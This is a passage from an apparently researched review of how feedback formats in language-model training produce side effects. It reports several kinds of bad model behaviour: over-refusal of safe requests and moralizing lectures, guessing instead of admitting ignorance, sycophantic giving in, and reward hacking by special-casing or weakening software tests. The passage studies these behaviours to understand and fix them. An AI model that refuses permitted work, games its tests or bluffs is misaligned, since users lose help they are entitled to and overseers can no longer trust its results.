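Their remedies also targeted the comparisons. Three of the 16 principles for this stage warn against answers that sound preachy, accusatory, condescending or overreactive. After reasoning step by step, the judge gave its preferred answer a probability close to 1, and training on such labels produced more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities, and a range of 40 to 60% worked best. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% preference implies a reward gap of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies only 0.41, so the limit greatly weakens the incentive to exaggerate. Bai and colleagues assessed these improvements by reading samples and didn't count preachy answers.

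The critiques may still have contributed. One revision instruction was to answer like an empathetic friend or therapist, which could have introduced the reassuring phrases. Reinforcement learning would then have amplified an existing habit. Bai and colleagues don't report how often the phrases appeared before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed.

The researchers tested whether the critique was necessary by asking models to revise answers without writing one. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques. The comparison could have shown whether critiques add caveats, but the researchers scored the revisions only for harmlessness.

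Helpfulness scores fell with each revision while harmlessness scores rose. That isn't good evidence of over-caution either, because removing advice on how to steal also makes an answer less helpful to the person who asked for it.

### Do critics invent faults?

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to find errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those rankings for reinforcement learning.

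On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but the model-written ones also contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT, and contractors working with CriticGPT produced fewer still.

Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but also more likely to include a spurious claim. Suppose each claim independently has a 15% chance of identifying the bug and a 20% chance of being spurious. A critique with four claims then catches the bug 48% of the time and includes a spurious claim 59% of the time. With eight claims, the figures are 73% and 83%.

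McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off without retraining. They generated 28 critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the choice favors more comments. Increasing $\lambda$ gave more complete critiques with more false alarms. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best model, because testing each one would have required a separate and expensive round of data collection and training.

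They also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic found real errors that people had missed, but most of its objections to these answers didn't justify a much lower rating.

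The wording of the request also affects how often a model finds fault. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 programming tasks. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirements, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. The more detailed prompts led to more misjudgments, with models often rejecting correct code. The third prompt put the yes-or-no verdict before the explanation and fix, so its wording seems to have influenced the verdict before the model wrote any criticism.

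*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) also found that requiring models to propose a fix makes them assume the code has a defect. Dropping the fix and having the model list the requirements first, then check the code against each one, reduced this bias. In *PatRe* (2026), a test of patent examination, models reviewing applications that deserved approval also often invented defects to justify rejecting them.

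But models don't find fault by default in every task. When *SLMJury* (2026) asked small models to judge whether solutions were correct, 60 to 65% of the best judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. Results also varied by model in a small test in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026). One version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 47% of 15 correct database queries as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 33%, and o3-mini flagged none. With so few queries, the differences weren't statistically significant.

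### Does the trained model become more cautious?

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) replicated Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's, and includes an example of the suspected mechanism. One user asked which bank robbers had been the most effective at getting away with it, and the model listed some famous ones. The model was then told to look for faults in its answer and for harmful assumptions in the user's message. It stated that "no offensive content could be found", but then objected that the question hinted at admiration for criminals. Its revised answer opened with a lecture on the severity of crime.

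In the comparison stage, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to the same question: a refusal on the odd grounds that answering would take too much research, and another lecture. Asked to choose the less harmful answer, GPT-4o picked the refusal. In this case, the critique led the model to moralize, and the comparison then rewarded it for evading the question.

After both stages, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Zhang attributes the lower score to refusals of toxic questions, but most of the drop came in the second turn of the conversations. The model also sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day, which may have contributed to the drop. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions used for fine-tuning. The model clearly picked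 up this flaw from the revisions, but it did so by copying demonstrations, not because of criticism as such.

Developers can also train a model to write critiques. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question $x$ and a possibly wrong answer $y$, and trained it to produce a critique $c$ by maximizing

$$\log P(c \mid x, y)$$

GPT-4o wrote the 50,000 critiques and judged about 56% of the answers to be correct, so the training data contained plenty of approval as well as criticism. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics tests after training on the critiques, compared with 50.4% after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's own answers. Its MT-Bench score was also higher, at 6.49 against 5.38. These results don't suggest that learning to criticize makes a model less useful, but a model could score higher and still add more caveats.

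*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) comes closer to measuring overcorrection. After fine-tuning on its own critiques, a model attempted the 30 problems of a mathematics competition and then revised its answers once. It corrected four wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. When trained on critiques from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it corrected six and again made one right answer wrong. The critiques helped overall, though mathematics problems give a model little opportunity to add needless warnings.

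Recent work on written principles has also focused on harm. *Statutory AI* (2026) ran four critique-and-revision loops on 1,000 prompts without any training, and compared Anthropic's approach with principles based on law. The share of vulnerable answers fell by at least 42 percentage points with Anthropic's approach and at least 52 with the legal principles. This measure can't show whether the loops also made harmless answers over-cautious, for example by adding unnecessary warnings.

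The claim that critiques make models over-cautious is therefore plausible but unproven. There is good evidence that critics sometimes invent faults, and a few examples show those faults turning into lectures or warnings. None of these studies isolates the effect of critiques on how often a trained model adds needless caveats. A suitable experiment would start with one base policy and one set of prompts, many of them harmless, and prepare four sets of demonstrations:

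| Training data | How the answers are prepared |
|---|---|
| Unrevised | The model's original answers |
| Direct revision | Answers revised according to a principle, without a critique |
| Fault required | Answers revised after a critique that must identify a fault |
| Approval allowed | As above, but the critic may approve an answer, which then stays unchanged |

The researchers would fine-tune a copy of the model on each set, with no comparison stage. People who don't know which copy wrote an answer would mark each caveat as useful or needless and count refusals of harmless requests. More needless caveats with "fault required" than with "direct revision" would suggest that the critique causes them. If the difference disappeared with "approval allowed", the cause would be the requirement to find a fault. Adding the same comparison stage to all four copies would show whether it strengthens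 the habit.

### Over-refusal without critiques

Models can become far too cautious without any critiques. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI trained a model on human safety judgments, the first version refused every safe request in the test. Annotators had rated four answers to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause these refusals.

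The mixed-pair argument about sycophancy applies here too, since a reward model can't learn that refusing a safe request is wrong unless its training data includes refusals that lose to helpful answers. Mu and colleagues added a refusal as a poor answer to every safe prompt and trained again. The new model no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of safe requests.

Their alternative, rule-based rewards, divides the safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

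$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that ideal answers score higher than flawed ones. Refusing a request that deserves an answer counts as a flaw and lowers the reward. When a refusal is appropriate, a brief apology scores higher than a lecture. This is essentially a rubric for each type of request, and unlike a general instruction to be less harmful, it penalizes too much caution as well as too little.

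People who knew the policy well evaluated the three resulting models:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards eliminated most of the needless refusals but made the model somewhat less safe than training on the human data did. Smaller grading models led to more over-refusal. Because the comparison changed both the source of the judgments and the way they entered training, it doesn't show that rules are inherently better than human ratings.

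The wording of demonstrations can cause needless refusals too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety demonstrations that open with a fixed refusal statement to ones that give only the reasons for declining. The fixed statement led to more false refusals, and so did a neutral opening with no safety language. Tying the statement to a particular word, such as "kill" or "steal", made the model comply less often with harmless requests containing that word. Constitutional AI's revisions usually explain an objection instead of using a stock refusal, so they might reduce over-refusal even if they add more warnings.

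### From refusals to safe completions

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes how developers have since moved further from bare refusals, toward answers that explain the problem or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training depends too heavily on how a request sounds. For example, OpenAI's earlier o3 model gave detailed specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

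Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. For each answer $i$, one reward model scores its helpfulness $h_i$ and another its safety $s_i$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i s_i$$

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and so earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, while a refusal that suggests a useful alternative and scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. For a harmless request, a complete answer can score close to 1 on both, so a needless refusal earns much less than answering would.

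To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illegal behavior, which ranged from harmless to malicious. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

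Helpfulness scores from an automated grader rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, and only slightly on clearly benign ones. The new model offered cautions, alternatives and permitted information where the refusal-trained model simply declined. The scale gives 1 point to a bare refusal and 2 to an answer with only safety education or general guidance, so replacing refusals with cautions raises the score. A complete answer to a harmless question earns 4 points, and the scale has no separate deduction for an unnecessary warning.

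## What do right-or-wrong rewards teach besides being right?

People and judge models react to an answer's tone, length and layout. A verifiable reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, regardless of these features, so flattery doesn't raise it. But "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a wrong answer, and there is no penalty for length.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model is 20% confident in an answer and is right on one in five such questions. Answering earns an average reward of 0.2, while responding "I don't know" earns 0. Answering would still have the higher average reward if the chance of being right were only 1%.

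A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a mistake costs $k$ points, a model whose chance of being right is $p$ earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,k$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward for a 20% guess | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.00 | 90% |

The tilting formula gives an idea of how strong the resulting habit could be. When a model can't recall a fact, training on other questions can teach it whether to guess, but not which guess is right. Suppose the base policy guesses on 30% of such questions and abstains on the rest. At a pressure of 10, a reward gap of 0.2 between guessing and abstaining raises the share of guesses to 76%. With a penalty of 1 for mistakes, the gap is −0.6 and the share falls to 0.1%. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their multiple-choice experiment.

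### Do benchmarks reward bluffing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this argument mainly to tests of finished models. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing. They prove that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge with a rubric and may score an admission of ignorance below an answer that contains errors. A model that bluffs will therefore outrank an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, and developers compete for these rankings.

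Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2). When the target is explicit, one model can do best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, since a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the rankings that reward guessing.

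One objection to making this the main explanation is that models invent facts before any reward training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They accept that the problem starts before reward training, and use the grading argument to explain why later training fails to remove it.

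*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that binary grading favors guessing but lists other sources of overconfidence, including preference training that rewards a confident tone. It also argues that models lack a way to separate their own ignorance from uncertainty in the question itself. This is a problem for the proposed penalty, which works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right only 20% of the time would answer even with a penalty of 9.

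The argument also shows which behavior scores best, but not that benchmarks caused it. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under two grading schemes and compare how often it guessed. Wrong answers also do more harm in some settings than in others. A programmer who can run a proposed fix loses little if it fails, so a heavy penalty for errors might suppress useful attempts. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude, as the paper acknowledges. A biography with one wrong date counts as wrong, just like one that is invented throughout.

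### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a different repair in training. Their model answers and also states its confidence $q$ from 0 to 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model states 20% confidence, but −0.45 if it states 90%. The best policy is to state the true chance $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This reward teaches the model to state low confidence in a guess rather than withhold it, since even a 20% guess earns slightly more than nothing.

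The logarithmic score also favors honest forecasts, but it could make a model do better by being wrong on purpose. An honest guess with 20% confidence would earn −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that the Brier score prevents this because it is bounded.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to be sure of the answer. They repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. The "other tests" in the table are six benchmarks they used to test the models trained on HotpotQA.

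| Measure | Untrained model | Right-or-wrong reward | With calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other tests, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other tests, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics, calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

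The calibration term lowered accuracy by less than one point on the training tasks and greatly reduced the calibration error. On unfamiliar tests the error was still 0.21, which is high.

According to the abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table supports this only for tests other than HotpotQA and mathematics. On those two, calibration error fell under the right-or-wrong reward too. The untrained model was already badly overconfident. If its confidence was too high throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which comes to about 93% on HotpotQA before training and 100% after. So the model's confidence did rise, but on HotpotQA its accuracy rose by more. On the other tests, confidence rose while accuracy barely changed, so calibration got worse.

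Prompting for more reflection was no substitute for the new reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether that model's answers were right, reduced the error to 0.07. Developers can thus improve confidence estimates without changing the model's reward, but they have to run a second large model. The experiments measured stated confidence, not abstention, so they don't show how often the models would guess if they could decline to answer.

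### How often do leading models guess?

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual knowledge test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The October figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort.

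| Model | Reported in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

A guessing rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with its guessing rate, this implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong. Its successor Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong, so although its guessing rate rose, its share of right answers grew much more than its share of wrong ones.

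These differences can't be traced to a supervision format, because the companies disclose too little about how they trained the models. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning used right-or-wrong rewards. If that also holds for these models, the rewards alone can't explain a range from 4% to 59%. Some developers, but not others, may have penalized mistakes or added demonstrations of saying "I don't know".

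Google's models differ just as widely. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a guessing rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and lists that Google model's training methods as undisclosed. Artificial Analysis has since revised the questions, so the old and new rates aren't strictly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't explain a drop from 88% to 4%. Google probably changed something in its training, but outsiders can't tell what.

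At least one prominent ranking has also made guessing less rewarding. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its main index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for not guessing. Suppose a model knows half the answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those, it earns 10 points, 5 for accuracy and 5 for not guessing. If it guesses on all of them, it earns 6, all for accuracy. This only partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since it applies to only one of the index's nine tests.

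### Passing the tests without solving the task

Software tests check a program on a limited set of inputs. A model that passes them earns a reward of 1, whether it solves the task or just recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If it has access to the test files, it may also be able to earn that reward by weakening the tests.

This kind of gaming earns a larger share of the reward on hard tasks. Suppose that 1% of the base policy's programs special-case the tests and always pass. Ideal tilting raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so special-casing programs make up about 1% of passing programs if 90% of the honest ones also pass, but 17% if only 5% do. Hidden tests and read-only test files reduce the opportunity for gaming, though any finite set of tests leaves some.

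Models can also learn to please a grader other than a test suite. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) warns of reward hacking by GPT-6.2 Astra and finds it very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value. This is one user's impression, and it doesn't identify the training that produced the behavior.

### Why does reasoning get longer?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, wrote increasingly long answers during training. Many researchers took this growth as a sign of better reasoning.

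Some extra thinking is useful. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Spelling helps because the model receives the word in chunks, such as "EEP", rather than as single letters. A right-or-wrong reward encourages steps like these because they lead to right answers. But it doesn't favor shorter solutions, since a correct solution earns 1 whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000.

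Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause in GRPO itself. The algorithm divides each answer's advantage $A_i$, its standardized reward within the group, by the answer's length, so each token receives the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

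| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, both get the same reward, but training pushes down each token of the shorter one ten times as hard. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less than short ones. Among right answers, training favors short ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a matching pattern in a related training method, where training on both right and wrong answers led to longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

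The net effect should then depend on how often the model fails. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions make responses longer until the model can solve most of them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It considers the bias more serious in a variant called GSPO.

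To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with standard GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions. In the example above, Dr. GRPO gives every token of a wrong answer −0.5, regardless of the answer's length. Under both methods, answers grew longer as rewards rose. Under standard GRPO, they kept growing after rewards began rising more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss in reasoning performance.

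The extra growth under standard GRPO was therefore mostly waste. The growth that both methods shared may include useful thinking, but we can't tell from length alone. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often than its base model did, but this didn't necessarily come with higher accuracy.

The other division, by the standard deviation, may encourage guessing. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9, but if eight are right, each one's advantage is 1. So a lucky guess on a hard question counts almost four times as much as a right answer to a question the model solves half the time. Without the division, it would count about twice as much.

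Neither division is part of the right-or-wrong format. The length bias can affect any reward, including the rubric scores in the padding experiments, many of which used GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, presents Dr. GRPO as one of the established fixes. Dr. GRPO is more targeted than a length penalty, which can also shorten useful reasoning and, in one preference-training experiment, left a model more overconfident.

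## Is the format to blame, or the annotators, the base model or the algorithm?

Suppose a lab moves from pairwise preferences to rubric scores, and its next model writes longer answers. The lab has probably also replaced its annotators with a judge model, collected answers from newer models, started from a different base model and switched from DPO to GRPO. Any of these changes could have lengthened the answers.

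Most of the evidence on fingerprints doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Even the medical comparison by Gunjal and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the format.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would use the same prompts, answers and judges for every format. Each prompt, like the bicarbonate question, would need a final answer that a program can check and an explanation that people can assess. A model would write eight answers to each prompt, and the judges would assess them in every format, with enough time between rounds to forget their earlier verdicts. Demonstrations and critiques create new text, so the researchers could add the judges' own answers and the revised answers to the shared pool for the other formats to cover too.

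The researchers would then use each format to pick a winner for every prompt, and fine-tune a copy of the base policy on the winners. Every format would enter training the same way, so the algorithm couldn't explain any differences. Repeating the experiment with GRPO would show whether the fingerprints depend on the algorithm. The researchers would also train one copy on winners picked at random, and any habit that appeared there couldn't come from the judges. Six formats and this control, three base models and five random seeds make 105 training runs per algorithm. That is feasible with small models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 120 of them to study how habits spread.

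This design still combines two effects of a format. Comparing answers may change what judges think of them, and recording only the winner discards information. To isolate the second effect, the researchers could collect one full assessment of each answer and convert it into every format. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) does something similar for translation. One model evaluates a translation, and another rewrites the evaluation in different forms with the same score, main issue and recommendation. The translator then uses each version to revise the same first draft. But the feedback only guides the revision and doesn't train the translator, so the design can't reveal lasting habits.

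### Six feedback types in simulated worlds

The closest existing experiment, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, covers ten simulated environments: six in which a body learns to run, walk, hop or swim, one with a robot arm and three with road traffic. Each environment has a known true reward, from which the researchers generated all the feedback. They collected 10,000 items of each feedback type, trained a reward model on each type, and used that model to train an agent with PPO. They repeated this with five feedback datasets.

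| Feedback type | What the simulated trainer provides | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behavior | Close to the true reward, but sensitive to noise |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches | Close to the true reward, but sensitive to noise |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behavior | Further from the true reward, but less affected by noise |
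| Correction | An expert's improvement on a given stretch | Further from the true reward; moderate noise sometimes helped the agent |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | Close to the true reward and fairly robust to noise |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | With descriptions, generally the best results for agents |

No type was best in every task. Demonstrations gave the best results in the swimming task, for example. A reward model's closeness to the true reward was also a poor predictor of how well the agent would do. In the humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that barely resembled the true one.

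The feedback types differed in their errors even though they all came from the same true reward, which supports the idea of format-specific fingerprints. But demonstrations and corrections also depended on an expert agent's behavior, and the researchers attribute the divergence to that dependence. So the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the feedback's source either.

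The results only partly carry over to language models. The simulated trainers made random errors, whereas human annotators have consistent tastes, such as a liking for lists. The study has no equivalent of an answer check, and its descriptions are much simpler than a rubric or a critique. The agents also started without anything like the habits a language model learns from web text. The researchers leave language models to future work.

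### Controlled comparisons in language models

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* shows that the same format can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answers are marked as better. Part of the preference data for the open model OLMo 3 pairs answers by Qwen3-32B with answers by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and marks the larger model's answers as better. The larger model is also 22.5 times as likely to give up a correct answer under pressure. After DPO on these pairs, OLMo gave in 35% of the time, up from about 12%. When the researchers swapped the labels to favor the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts, answers and algorithm.

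They also changed the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that use both preferred and rejected answers matched or exceeded DPO. One of the six, KTO, doesn't need pairs, so pairing wasn't essential to the effect, but training on rejected answers seems to have mattered a great deal.

The algorithm can also matter when the format is an answer check. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than rejection sampling on the same carefully chosen prompts. Repeating the rejection sampling three times, each time with answers from the updated model, recovered 3.2 of those points. The study used one base model, one family of synthetic tasks and three seeds, and measured only accuracy.

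Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied both the base model and the training method. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions. They then trained three base models with SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. Every sequence exaggerated the imbalance in the data, so a model trained mostly on one group's answers gave those answers even more often than they appeared in the data. Even SFT alone did this, although ideal SFT would only reproduce the proportions.

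The order of the training methods affected the exaggeration more than the choice of base model. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last and strong when DPO came last, even if the model had gone through both. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers nearly all agree, which leaves GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. But each method received its signal in a different form, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the format.

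The amount of training also matters. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained five models with six methods and measured their mathematical accuracy and how easily users could trick them into harmful answers. After 25,000 tokens of training, the results clustered by model family. By 400,000 tokens, they had begun to cluster by training method. A short experiment may therefore overstate how much the base model would matter in a full training run.

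The judged answers also have to differ in the trait under study. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that widely used preference datasets hardly changed the values that models had learned in SFT, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers used answers whose values differed more, preference training did change the models' values, and the result depended on the algorithm.

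### Random rewards that improved one model

The most striking evidence for the base model's role comes from rewards that carry no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
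| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

The same random and wrong rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

Much of the difference came from a habit the Qwen model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers before training, but those answers were less accurate than its answers without code (39.9% against 61.5%).

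Shao and colleagues then induced the habit by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell by 19.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When they rewarded boxed answers only if these contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. With the wrong-answer reward, it still improved on MATH-500 without Python, so code explains only part of the gains.

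Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python more often after training with right-or-wrong rewards, but it also did so when the rewards were random, so the format could not have caused the change. Someone who studied only this model might have concluded that right-or-wrong rewards teach models to write Python.

### Why did random rewards help?

Random rewards should push a model equally often in every direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion. With a threshold of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move to 0.4 or 0.6 before the rule applies. A token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the rule limits only decreases. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. Without clipping, random rewards no longer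 produced a consistent gain.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training with correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable gain.

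They also found that part of the MATH-500 gain came from the model adjusting to the prompt. The official chat template lowered the base model's score, and training mostly restored it to the level reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported starting scores below those in official or standardized tests, which makes the gains look larger.

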